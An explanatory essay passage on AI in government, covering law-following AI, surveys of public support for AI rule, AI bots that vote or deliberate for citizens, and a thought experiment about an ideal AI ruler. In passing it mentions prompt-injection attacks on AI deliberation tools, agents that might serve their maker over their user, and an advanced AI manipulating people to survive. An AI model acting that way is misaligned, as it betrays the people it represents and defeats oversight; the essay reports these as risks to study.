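Laws are often unclear, so an AI that may refuse illegal orders needs a way to decide what is illegal. It could rely on its own reading, but O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that this might lead it to radical conclusions that no court shares. If thousands of government systems acted on such a reading, the AI would in effect have changed the law. At a workshop of more than 40 scholars in Cambridge in August 2025, participants asked whether a law-following AI should go by the literal words of a statute or by its purpose. Judges themselves disagree about this, so whoever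 chooses the method for the AI makes a political choice.

The AI could instead predict what a court would decide. This ties its judgment to a human institution that people already accept, though it would have to ignore some accurate predictions, such as that a judge would take a bribe or that the president would issue a pardon. A larger problem is that courts never rule on many of the limits on the executive, so a system that decides whether a secret military operation is lawful may have no rulings to learn from.

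Within the US executive branch, the president's lawyers in the Office of Legal Counsel already settle such questions by issuing opinions that officials treat as binding. In August 2002 the office defined torture so narrowly that very brutal interrogations could fall outside the definition. Goldsmith withdrew that opinion in 2004, when he headed the office. An AI that accepted the office's opinions as law would have used the narrow definition for almost two years, while one that rejected them would have overruled the president's lawyers on its own authority. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether a statute requiring such refusals would unconstitutionally restrict the president's power to interpret the law.

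Giving judges the final word also concentrates power. If a single trial judge could change how every government AI reads a statute, presidents and companies would put enormous pressure on that judge, and a mistaken ruling would affect all of those AIs at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. That would make it harder to pick a friendly judge, but the AI would still need to know what to do before the panel ruled.

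The law also contains rules that nobody expects officials to enforce every time. An AI that refused any order involving a technical breach could bring an agency to a halt, and officials might then replace it with one that checks legality less strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude in their workshop report that perfect obedience is probably the wrong standard for many laws. Someone would then have to decide which breaches are minor enough for an AI to overlook.

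Legislators can sometimes make the decision easier. In 1998 Congress made it a crime for the president, the vice-president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. IRS employees who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general. A law-following AI could apply this rule to Dean's list without guessing his motives, and it could send the report within seconds. But the president can dismiss the inspector general, so the check would still depend on a person who is willing to act before being dismissed.

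## What citizens say about being governed by AI

An AI that ran a government would need people to go along with it, and no law can guarantee that. The votes for AI candidates are little evidence of whether people would, but researchers can ask them directly in surveys. The first surveys made headlines when they found that a quarter, and later half, of Europeans liked the idea of machines in place of politicians. Later studies have found much less support, partly because their questions were different.

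### The IE University polls

In January 2019 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. A quarter said they would rather have AI than politicians make decisions about governing their country, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* Diego Rubio, the centre's executive director, thought this probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians.

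In its announcement, IE University pointed to a paradox, because 70% of respondents also wanted politicians to curb automation, even if that slowed technological progress. But the 25% who wanted AI to govern and the 70% who wanted automation curbed may have been different people, since the two figures add up to less than 100%.

In 2021 the centre asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about giving some of their national MPs' seats to an AI with access to their data. NBC Washington reports that 51% of Europeans and about 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60% of Americans were against. According to Lechterman, approval was 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. IE University announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace national MPs with robots, although the question was about only some of the seats.

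The poll question also combined two proposals, reducing the number of members of parliament and giving the removed members' seats to AI. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, points out that people who said yes may have wanted only a smaller parliament. In September 2020, eight months before the poll came out, about 70% of Italian voters approved cutting their parliament from 945 elected members to 600, in a referendum that did not involve AI.

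The samples were also small, averaging about 250 people per country, so a national figure could easily be off by six points. That hardly affects the gap between China and Britain, but it makes smaller differences between countries unreliable. The American answers were 40% for and 60% against, with nobody undecided, so the pollsters apparently either pushed people without a view to choose a side or left them out.

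### Helping politicians and replacing them

Asking about assistance and replacement separately is clearer, as Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) did in *Democracy by algorithm?*. In November 2024, they asked online panels in Britain and Japan to think about how AI would advance over the next few years and to rate two uses of it from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). One was "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions", and the other was "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians".

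The 990 British respondents rated AI assistance 2.12 on average and AI decision-making 1.40. Almost half gave assistance the lowest score, and nearly four in five gave decision-making the lowest score. The 2,117 Japanese respondents were less negative, with averages of 2.48 and 2.21. Their ratings of assistance were spread more evenly across the scale, but most of them also disliked AI making the decisions.

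People clearly prefer assistance to replacement, but the average score for assistance is still below the midpoint of 3 in both countries. The preference is much weaker in Japan, where the two averages differ by about a quarter of a point, than in Britain, where they differ by almost three quarters. These figures leave out anyone who didn't answer every question in the analysis, about a quarter of the British sample and a fifth of the Japanese. Some of those people may not have had a settled opinion.

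König divided the range more finely. He asked 1,115 Germans aged 18 to 74 about six uses of AI, which gave it more and more authority:

1. doing routine administrative tasks
2. doing complex administrative tasks
3. informing political decisions, for example in ministries
4. assisting members of parliament
5. taking decisions that politicians would otherwise take
6. standing for election

Only routine administration scored above the midpoint. The last two scored very low, with only about 10% of respondents rating them at the midpoint or higher. König had first explained AI and given examples of it assisting or replacing professionals in other fields, so respondents had some idea of what they were rejecting.

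In a later article, *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara report a similar pattern lower down in government. British and Japanese citizens were fairly open to AI for routine administrative work, but less so for complex or discretionary decisions. The article also cites earlier British surveys in which people strongly preferred an official to make the final decision after AI had analysed the information or suggested an answer.

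None of this shows that the public would accept de facto automation, in which ministers keep their offices but always follow the machine. Neither König nor Pickering and colleagues asked about this arrangement, although it is the more likely way for AI to take over political decisions. Someone who supports AI that helps parliamentarians presumably imagines a parliamentarian who reads the advice and sometimes rejects it. A government could truthfully claim public support for AI "assistance" and use it to justify an arrangement that most of the same people would reject.

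### Who is open to the idea

König found only weak evidence for Rubio's view that mistrust of politicians makes people want AI. Germans who were more satisfied with how democracy worked were a little less willing to let AI replace politicians, but feeling alienated from politicians made no clear difference.

By contrast, Pickering and colleagues found that Japanese respondents who trusted their government more were also more supportive of AI both assisting with decisions and making them. In Britain, people who trusted the government more were also more supportive of AI assistance, but trust had no clear link to support for AI making the decisions. One plausible reason is that people expect the government to run the AI, and someone who thinks ministers are dishonest has little reason to trust a system that those ministers chose.

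Hostility to particular politicians may matter more than general discontent. *Ad Machina*, an experiment that Matthew DiGiuseppe presented at a conference, tested this on about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked them whether they would support AI setting the US Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed the Fed's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link Powell to either party. Respondents who were told that a president from the other party had appointed Powell supported AI more than those told that one from their own party had.

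Among people who changed their view of Powell's politics because of this information, support for AI rose by as much as 60% of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 94%. If the answers were about as spread out as in the British and Japanese surveys, that would be a little over half a point on a five-point scale. The abstract of a preprint of *Ad Machina* gives the increase as "over 45%", presumably also of a standard deviation. Neither figure is the share of people who switched to supporting AI.

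The effect is fairly large, but the job is unusual. Americans already leave interest rates to an unelected expert who works towards published goals for inflation and employment. They might feel differently about a machine that decides whether to go to war. The result is also a change in support, which doesn't establish that most people preferred AI to a chair from the other side.

*Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, 2022) found a weaker version of the same effect in an American experiment on who should review welfare applications. Black participants preferred a Black official to either AI or an official of another race, and had no clear preference between those two. Participants in general expected AI to be more efficient than officials but worse at applying equity.

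People's ideas of democracy also matter, at least when AI would replace politicians. König measured how strongly his respondents agreed with five such ideas:

| Idea of democracy | Link to support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|
| Liberal: people hold different views and can keep challenging decisions | Lower support |
| Populist: politics should carry out the one true will of the people | Lower support |
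| Majoritarian-relativist: all views are equally valid, and politics should give people what they currently want | Higher support |
| Post-democratic: politicians should get on with governing without bothering citizens | Higher support |
| Technocratic: experts should find the best policies | No clear link |

The last result is surprising, since a brilliant machine sounds like the ideal technocrat. König suggests that people who want experts in charge are thinking of human experts. That may be right, but his measure of technocratic views was only just reliable enough, and some versions of it did give a weak positive link. The other results make more sense. If politics is a service that should give people what they want, it doesn't matter much who provides it, but if it is a continuing argument among citizens, a machine that announces the best answer can't replace it.

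These ideas hardly predicted support for AI in administration or as an aid to politicians. The best predictor was general optimism about AI, which mattered less than half as much for support for replacing politicians. Pickering and colleagues found that British graduates were more supportive than non-graduates of AI that assists parliamentarians, but less supportive of AI that makes the decisions, after accounting for attitudes to AI.

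### Failure by success

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react to hearing that AI does government work well. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, recruited 1,201 people in Britain through the online panel Prolific, and analysed answers from 1,198. The sample resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation.

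Each participant read three descriptions of government work: handling taxes, approving welfare benefits, and assessing the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. Each description was randomly assigned to show human officials doing the work, AI doing it with clear benefits, or AI doing it with the same benefits and one added risk. Participants then rated how much they trusted the government, for example to make "quick and good decisions". They also rated how much they agreed that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and that anonymous forces made decisions that affected their lives.

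Reading about AI and its benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. But it also made people feel less in control:

| What participants read | Sense of losing control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Human officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | about 4.5 |
| The same, but the state comes to depend on the AI | 5.43 |
| The same, but people may be unable to challenge its decisions | 5.36 |
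| The same, but it is hard to see how the AI decides | 5.43 |

Reading about any one of the three risks lowered trust below the level for human officials, even though participants had just read about the benefits. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which AI's early success makes a government dependent on it, and that dependence makes later failures hard to fix. Suppose a tax office introduces AI and refunds start to arrive in days instead of months. People are pleased, so ministers extend the system to welfare and bail, and experienced staff leave because they have little to do. Then the system starts rejecting valid claims. Nobody left in the office can work out why, appeals fail, and returning to the old way would take years. People lose trust in the government as well as in the AI.

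The idea applies the principal-agent problem to AI. By that reasoning, a superintelligence would be the extreme case, because it would bring the largest benefits and officials would be least able to manage without it.

The experiment supports only part of this story. It shows that people like the benefits of AI but still feel less in control, and that they react badly when told explicitly about the risks. It doesn't show that a government's early success leads to a later loss of trust, because that would require following real people for years. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that they could only approximate the future by telling participants about expected problems.

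The comparison also favored human officials, because some participants read a warning about AI's faults but nobody read a similar warning about officials. People who had just read about a tax office that loses letters and takes 18 months to hear an appeal might also have felt out of control. Even when no AI was involved, the average score for feeling out of control was slightly above the midpoint. The descriptions covered administrative work, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about political leadership. People may care more about control over decisions to raise taxes than over checks on whether someone filled in a tax return correctly.

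### Why the early polls look so different

Later studies found much less support than the early polls. König reports that about 45% of Germans approved in the 2021 poll, but when he asked his own German respondents about AI making politicians' decisions or standing for election, only about 10% answered at or above the midpoint of the scale. In Britain, 31% approved in 2021, but in 2024 nearly four in five respondents gave AI decisions the lowest possible score.

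Wording is a better explanation for the German difference than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, after both surveys. The 2021 question also offered a smaller parliament, and it left most seats with humans. Human members could outvote an AI with 50 seats in a parliament of 600 on every issue, but they couldn't outvote an AI that takes decisions for politicians. The 2019 question is also hard to interpret, because the World Economic Forum's article describes it once as a choice to have AI make policy decisions and once as a choice to have AI "guide" them. Many people who would accept guidance from an AI would reject one that makes the decisions.

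Poll results also depend on the answer options. Someone with a mild, half-serious liking for the idea counts fully as "in favour" in a poll that reports only two sides, but might choose 3 on a five-point scale. Some people may also say they want to replace politicians with AI as a way of complaining about them, which is satisfying when nothing will happen as a result. The few votes for AI candidates suggest that far fewer people would act on the idea than support it in polls.

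However, making the question more realistic doesn't always reduce support. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) report an experiment with 1,205 Germans in summer 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies. Participants read a text of about 250 words on how a region would choose sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI proposed the sites using technical data and information about local opinion. In the other, a citizens' council proposed them. In both versions, regional officials had to approve the sites.

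Participants thought the AI version gave people slightly less influence, rating it about 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for the citizens' council. Lünich and colleagues found no detectable difference in how fair the process seemed, how well people thought it would achieve its goals, or whether they accepted the decision. Yet they cite another German survey in which only about 15% of people favoured using AI in political decisions. They suggest that people may be sceptical of "AI in politics" in the abstract but more pragmatic about a specific problem.

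That is convincing, though the scenario also kept humans in charge of the final decision. The citizens' council was a demanding comparison, since most planning decisions don't involve one. Compared with an ordinary planning office, the AI might have done no worse. So a government could probably introduce AI into one practical decision after another without much protest, even if most citizens would reject the whole programme if asked about it.

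Some participants also read a quotation in which Germany's economics minister, Robert Habeck, described energy as a weapon. The quotation had no detectable effect on how they judged either version, although a threat to national security might make people more willing to rely on a machine. The war was already in the news every day, so participants who didn't read the quotation may have felt threatened too.

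### Opinions about a superintelligence

People answering these surveys were probably thinking of the AI they knew. König and Pickering et al. told respondents to allow for future progress, but neither described a system that could do a minister's job better than any human. A respondent who pictures a chatbot that invents facts has a good reason to reject government by AI, but that reason wouldn't apply to a superintelligence.

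Better performance would probably win some people over. In all these countries, those who see AI as beneficial are more willing to use it in government, and König suggests that good experiences with commercial AI could spread to politics. But König also cites Starke and Lünich's earlier German study of decision-making in the European Union, which concluded that people may find AI unacceptable even if it produces better results. Wuttke and colleagues' participants likewise felt less in control when they read only about benefits.

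A survey could separate these objections by describing an AI as worse than, equal to or far better than a good minister, and varying whether parliament could overrule or dismiss it. If support rose with the AI's ability whether or not parliament kept control, most people's objection would be that AI isn't good enough yet. If support rose only when parliament kept control, they would be objecting to being ruled by something they couldn't remove. The second objection would matter much more for superintelligence, because making the AI more capable wouldn't answer it.

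### Whether popular support would make AI rule legitimate

After citing the 2021 poll, Lechterman asks whether people have good reasons to want artificial political leadership. A survey can't show whether they do, because it measures only perceived legitimacy. In 1937 only about a third of Americans told Gallup that they would vote for a woman for president if she was qualified in every other respect. The public's reluctance was a serious obstacle for any woman who wanted the job, but it was not a good reason to exclude women. Low support for AI rulers could likewise be a prejudice that people later regret, although an AI differs from a human candidate in ways that might justify refusing it.

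High support can be just as misleading. The Chinese respondents who liked the idea of an AI in parliament can't vote out their national leaders, so they would give up less by accepting one than a German or a Briton would. They may have had good reason to prefer a machine to their current legislators, but that wouldn't give the machine a right to rule them.

Public opinion still matters a great deal if legitimacy depends on citizens authorising their rulers, because most citizens don't want to authorise an AI. But a survey answer is a poor substitute for authorisation. Respondents spend a few minutes on the question, usually without hearing the other side, and know that their answer has no consequences. Instrumentalists, who care only about results, also have reason to pay attention to surveys. People who think a government has no right to rule are more likely to dodge its taxes and ignore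 its laws, so even a very wise AI might govern badly if most people rejected it.

The partisan effect in *Ad Machina* suggests that some people may want AI to govern mainly to avoid accepting the other party's rule. That is a concern because a legitimate government gives people who lost an election a reason to accept its decisions anyway. This support could also disappear when their own party wins, so after each election the losing side might want AI to govern and the winning side would feel cheated of its victory.

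A persuasive AI makes approval even harder to interpret. Systems in 2026 can already change people's opinions more than champion debaters can, at least in text and for a while. If a superintelligence governed for five years and 80% of citizens then approved, it might have won their support by governing well or by persuading them. People surveyed before it took power would be free of its influence, but they would have no experience of being governed by it.

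## Software that represents citizens in place of politicians

Most of those surveys asked about AI that would make decisions for everyone. The physicist César Hidalgo instead wants each citizen to have an AI representative that would vote as that citizen would. Nobody would have to let a machine decide what is good for them, and millions of these representatives could in theory do the voting that a parliament does now. Researchers have begun to test whether software can infer what a particular person wants, and whether it can help people who disagree find a position they can all accept.

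### One senator per citizen

In a 2018 TED talk, Hidalgo argued that direct democracy fails because people lack the attention for it. In one two-year American Congress, the House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000, or nearly 90 a week in total. People often don't take part even when there is much less to read. In his FAQ, *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo notes that Madrid let residents vote on how to spend €30 million, yet only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes.

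His system would work like this:

1. A citizen creates a bot and gives it data, such as reading habits, social media activity and answers to questionnaires.
2. The citizen chooses a prediction algorithm from an open market to which anyone can contribute, and can switch at any time.
3. The bot reads each bill and predicts how its owner would vote.
4. The owner checks the predictions and corrects mistakes. They can leave the bot on autopilot, make it ask before every vote, or choose something in between.
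5. The system adds up the votes.

Politicians would still write the bills at first. Hidalgo suggests that an algorithm could later write a law designed to win a certain percentage of the votes. Lechterman describes bots that also negotiate with each other over legislation, but in Hidalgo's own account the bots only predict and vote, and people rewrite a bill that gets too little support.

Hidalgo spoke of "automating" politicians, but he says he isn't proposing to replace existing democracies. He wants universities, libraries and charities to run experiments with no legal force. If such a system became binding, a citizen who left it on autopilot would resemble a minister who signs whatever an AI recommends.

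### Two ways to decide on a road charge

Suppose a city proposes to charge drivers £6 to enter the centre in the morning. Nadia, a nurse, drives to a hospital there for a shift that starts at six.

Under Hidalgo's scheme, Nadia's bot has learned that she worries about air pollution but usually opposes new taxes. It predicts that she would vote against the charge and, on autopilot, votes no. If she has set it to require her approval, she might read that the money would pay for early buses, change her mind and vote yes. The city then counts the bots' votes.

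Jamie Susskind's "data democracy", from his 2018 book *Future Politics*, could work without voting. As Lechterman describes it, a central system would collect data on people's travel, purchases, searches and even metabolism to build a detailed picture of public opinion. The system might infer from Nadia's driving into the centre five days a week that cheap driving matters to her. But she drives because no bus runs at five in the morning, and her travel records wouldn't show whether she likes driving.

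Susskind imagines politicians using this picture when they make decisions. Lechterman adds that if politicians only process preferences, a computer might do it more reliably and could set the charge itself. Both schemes are still meant to give citizens what they want, unlike rule by an AI that follows its own judgment about the common good.

### How well models predict a person's choices

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested the prediction step in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. They used data from a website where 267 Brazilians chose between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from facts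 such as age, education, location and political orientation.

The best model, Llama 2, predicted 76.7% of choices correctly, compared with 70.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 69.4% for Mistral and 69.3% for Falcon. Guessing would be right about half the time. The models were usually more accurate than assuming that people always prefer their own candidate's policies. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, where party loyalty doesn't help.

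All six models were worse at predicting conservatives and centrists than liberals, and worse at predicting people without a college education than graduates. This could matter more than the average error rate. If a share $p$ of citizens supports the road charge, and the bots are right about a share $a$ of supporters and a share $b$ of opponents, then the bots will report support of

$$\hat{p} = pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

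Suppose that 48% of citizens support the charge. If the bots correctly identify the views of 70% of the people on each side, they report 49.2% support and the charge fails, as it should. If they are correct for 75% of supporters but only 65% of opponents, their overall accuracy is still about 70%, but they report 54.2% support and the charge passes against the majority's wishes.

Gudiño and colleagues had more success with the group as a whole. They scored each policy by how often people chose it over an alternative. The scores from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. So software like this may be better suited to improving the accuracy of a small opinion poll than to representing any one person.

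*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), reprints these results, but the models date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones may do better. The test was also harder than the task Hidalgo has in mind, because the models had seen no earlier choices by the people whose votes they were predicting. Nadia's bot would have years of her own answers and corrections to learn from.

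### Agents that debate while their owners are away

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that comes closer to Lechterman's negotiating bots. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views and joins debates in their absence. The agents write opinions, propose statements for the whole group and rank each other's proposals. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 debates.

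The agents tended to write similar opinions. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible similarity between two texts, opinions in the same debate averaged 0.745 when agents wrote them from their notes alone and 0.649 when they had first interviewed their users on the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The agents may have filled gaps in their notes with views from the language model, but users of such a site may also agree on a lot.

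Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site's own software had ever revised an opinion, even though the site sends a weekly email about something the agent has done. The others may have been happy with their agents, but Hidalgo's scheme relies on owners to notice mistakes, and the general public might check even less than these users, who had volunteered for an experiment. Correcting the notes also doesn't change what an agent said in earlier debates, so owners have more to correct if their agents debate often.

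### The Habermas Machine

Politicians also look for compromises that people who disagree can accept. The main test of AI in this role is a Google DeepMind experiment, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). The system, called the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

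People in groups of about five each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the system combined these predicted rankings like votes in a ranked-choice election. Participants then ranked the best drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new versions, which the group ranked again.

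The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for writing statements their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, though, and an experienced politician might have done better.

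Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a 4–1 split scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. One person switching sides in a group of five changes the score by up to 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person switching in every fifth group. Reading each other's opinions without a mediator had no such effect. But groups also seemed to converge in the rounds where a human mediator beat the machine, which suggests having a mediator may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

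The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and 36% after criticism. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one heard from no experts.

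### Second thoughts since 2024

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) find several weaknesses in the machine. Its design didn't ensure that the drafts covered the range of opinions in the group, so even if the rankings were counted fairly, the options might leave out some opinions. The model that predicts rankings may also wrongly predict the preferences of people who struggle to explain their views or don't write in standard English. And participants who never meet may not build the trust they would need to put an agreement into practice.

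They also worry about larger groups. The experiment never went beyond five participants, and a statement meant to please 1,000 people might be too bland to be useful and would be hard to check. They suggest dividing the 1,000 into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process with groups of tables, so that people could inspect the result at every stage.

Habermolt, which shares an author with both papers, partly supports the worry about blandness. AI judges rated the site's method of choosing a statement best of ten at reflecting the agents' views, but gave the statements it chose only about 2 out of 5 for being concrete enough to act on. People in Nadia's city might all agree that transport should be clean and fair, but the council still wouldn't know whether to charge £6.

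Other critics question whether such software should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation, in which people reason freely and don't have to agree. A politician who always accepted the most popular compromise would represent a minority poorly, and a machine trained to win approval has the same fault.

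Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if they don't share every view in it.

Some people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The study didn't test a working system. If sceptics did stay away from one, the deliberation's results would mostly reflect the views of people who like AI.

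### Hall's case for stronger voters

The political economist Andy Hall would rather use AI to help voters than to replace the people they elect. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall (2026) uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens and governments understand issues and act on them, rather than superintelligence in the usual sense. He wants AI to inform people better, represent them faithfully, and operate under rules that stop AI companies from dominating the public.

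An AI delegate could follow council meetings, flag decisions that affect its owner, comment on proposed rules and suggest how to vote. Nadia's delegate might warn her about the road charge and help her write to her councillor about early shifts. She would still choose the councillors who decide on the charge.

Hall acknowledges that such agents can behave badly. When his team gave agents repetitive work, more of them began to express grievances in Marxist terms, which is a problem for a delegate that should keep its owner's politics. In another experiment, small changes to the wording of a shareholder proposal could reverse an AI's advice on how to vote. When he asked a group of agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and achieved almost nothing else.

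Hall's approach has a big advantage over Hidalgo's because it keeps politicians whom voters can question and dismiss. But the two approaches can become similar, since Hall allows that delegates might one day make policy alongside human supervisors, and a voter who follows every suggestion has in practice automated her vote. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which develops AI, and to two other firms, though he says his writing is independent and he argues for limits on AI companies' power.

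### What people do and what they want

Lechterman objects to data democracy because behaviour is a poor guide to what people value. Someone who scrolls through bad news until two in the morning may wish they could stop. Even if a system could identify people's real preferences, some would rest on ignorance or hatred, and it isn't obvious that a government should satisfy them.

A defender could reply that elections count ignorant and hateful votes too, and that a vote every four years reveals almost nothing about people's views on road charges. Behaviour can also expose problems that nobody has thought to ask about. Travel data might show that 3,000 people drive into Nadia's city before the first bus. That is a good reason to collect such data, with people's permission, but the council would learn about the drivers' circumstances, not what they would want done. Hidalgo's bots have an advantage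 here because owners who make the effort can correct them.

### Preferences that change through argument

Many democratic theorists think that people work out what they want partly by arguing with others. Lechterman says that both Hidalgo's proposal and data democracy neglect this. A bot trained on Nadia's past opinions can't account for what she would think after hearing a shopkeeper and the mother of a child with asthma speak at a public meeting.

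People also change their minds after experiencing a policy. Most people in Stockholm opposed a congestion charge before the city tried one for seven months in 2006, but a majority of the city's voters backed it in a referendum after the trial. Accurate bots would have reported the initial opposition, and the trial might never have happened. But the example is awkward for defenders of politicians, because the city's leading party had promised not to introduce a charge and broke that promise after a deal with the Greens.

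Hidalgo replies that his bots would encourage debate, because people could compare how a "congress of avatars" and the real one would vote on gun law or immigration. The Habermas Machine shows that AI can help people change their minds, but its participants wrote the opinions and criticisms themselves. Low and colleagues say it is still unclear whether a debate between agents changes the views of the people they represent. So far, there is much better evidence for AI that helps people argue than for AI that argues on their behalf.

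In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) fears that AI could weaken public debate even when people cast their own votes. He expects AI to make citizens' initiatives cheap and frequent, because it can draft a proposal, find likely supporters and send each voter a different argument. Voters would then no longer share a debate. He proposes a compulsory pause after an initiative qualifies for the ballot, to leave time for moderated public discussion before the vote. A parliament of bots would need such a pause even more, because it could vote within seconds.

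### Who builds the bots

Even accurate bots can produce a bad result if someone else controls the questions. If the only options are a £6 charge and no charge, Nadia's bot can't vote for £3 or for an exemption for night workers. Whoever designs the system also decides how often a bot consults its owner and what it does when it is unsure. And outsiders may try to manipulate the system. Gudiño-Rosero studies attacks in which people put instructions to the AI in their contributions to push the group's statement their way.

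Hidalgo proposes keeping any one company from controlling the system. He compares it to email, which many organisations provide, and wants citizens to store their own data and choose among competing algorithms. This would make it harder to rig every bot at once. But competing algorithms may run on the same few language models and share those models' mistakes. Hall asks whether an agent would faithfully file a complaint against the company that built its model. He wants technical safeguards that would reveal when an agent serves the company instead of its user.

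Hidalgo's later idea, an algorithm that writes laws to win approval, would make this problem worse. It could test thousands of drafts on the bots and keep the most popular. Some drafts would score well only because the bots had predicted their owners' views wrongly, and the algorithm would find more of these as it tried more drafts. It might also win approval most easily by taking money from 49% of citizens and spending it on the other 51%. Human politicians can do the same, so constitutional limits would matter at least as much as they do now.

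### What accurate bots would leave undone

Suppose that every bot predicted its owner's vote perfectly. Their decisions could still fail to add up. Imagine that Nadia's city can pay for new buses only with a road charge or by cutting clinics, and that its citizens fall into three equal groups:

| | New buses | Road charge | Cuts to clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second third | Yes | No | Yes |
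| Last third | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

Each group has a plan that works, but the majority votes for buses and against both ways of paying for them. Hidalgo complains that politicians are packages full of compromises, but those packages help a government make its promises consistent. Bots could vote on whole budgets instead, but someone would have to decide which budgets to offer.

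Passing a law is also only part of governing. After the vote, someone has to choose a contractor for the cameras, supervise the officials who run them and decide what to do when the system fines an ambulance. If a bridge cracks overnight, there may be no bill to vote on. A neighbouring city asked to share the cost of a bus route needs a partner who can keep a promise, but a million bots might reverse the decision the following week.

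Nobody would have to answer for the result, either. If the charge emptied the shops in the centre, people could vote out a mayor who had championed it, but they would have nobody to vote out if bots had made the decision. Nadia might not even know how her bot had voted.

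## The thought experiment of a perfect machine ruler

Hidalgo's bots would try to do what their owners want, but Lechterman also imagines an AI "algocrat" that governs by its own judgment about justice and the common good, and gets better results than any democracy. No such system exists, but imagining one sets aside the usual complaints about AI, such as that it makes things up or serves the company that owns it. If people would still have good reason to refuse the algocrat, the reason can't be that it governs badly.

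### How the algocrat would rule

The algocrat would learn about justice by reading everything people have digitised, from Confucius and Darwin to patents and restaurant menus. Much of this material is biased, and much of the recent material is poor. Lechterman supposes that a truly intelligent system could correct for these flaws, since it would also have read the critics of bias and wouldn't rank a celebrity above a great philosopher for having more likes.

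The machine would know what citizens wanted without having to obey them. It might impose the £6 road charge even if 60% of the city were opposed, because it gave more weight to children with asthma than to drivers' dislike of paying. Or it might decide that the drivers' wishes should prevail here.

Instrumentalists, who judge power by its results, support democracy because it tends to be better than other systems at protecting human rights, settling conflicts peacefully and making people prosperous. If the algocrat did all of this better, they would have the same reason to support the algocrat. Instrumentalists can object that real AI systems are biased, that hackers could take them over, or that an advanced one might manipulate people to survive. These objections apply only to flawed machines, and Lechterman argues that once the flaws were fixed, a consistent instrumentalist would have a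 moral obligation to hand over power.

Instrumentalists are a little less committed to accepting the algocrat than this suggests. John Stuart Mill valued democracy partly because citizens learn to consider other people's interests when they have to decide public questions. If instrumentalists count this effect among the results that matter, they have a reason not to let the algocrat decide everything, since citizens would then have no public questions to decide. The obligation also applies only if the machine really is better, and passing tests wouldn't prove that it was.

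### Writers who would hand over power

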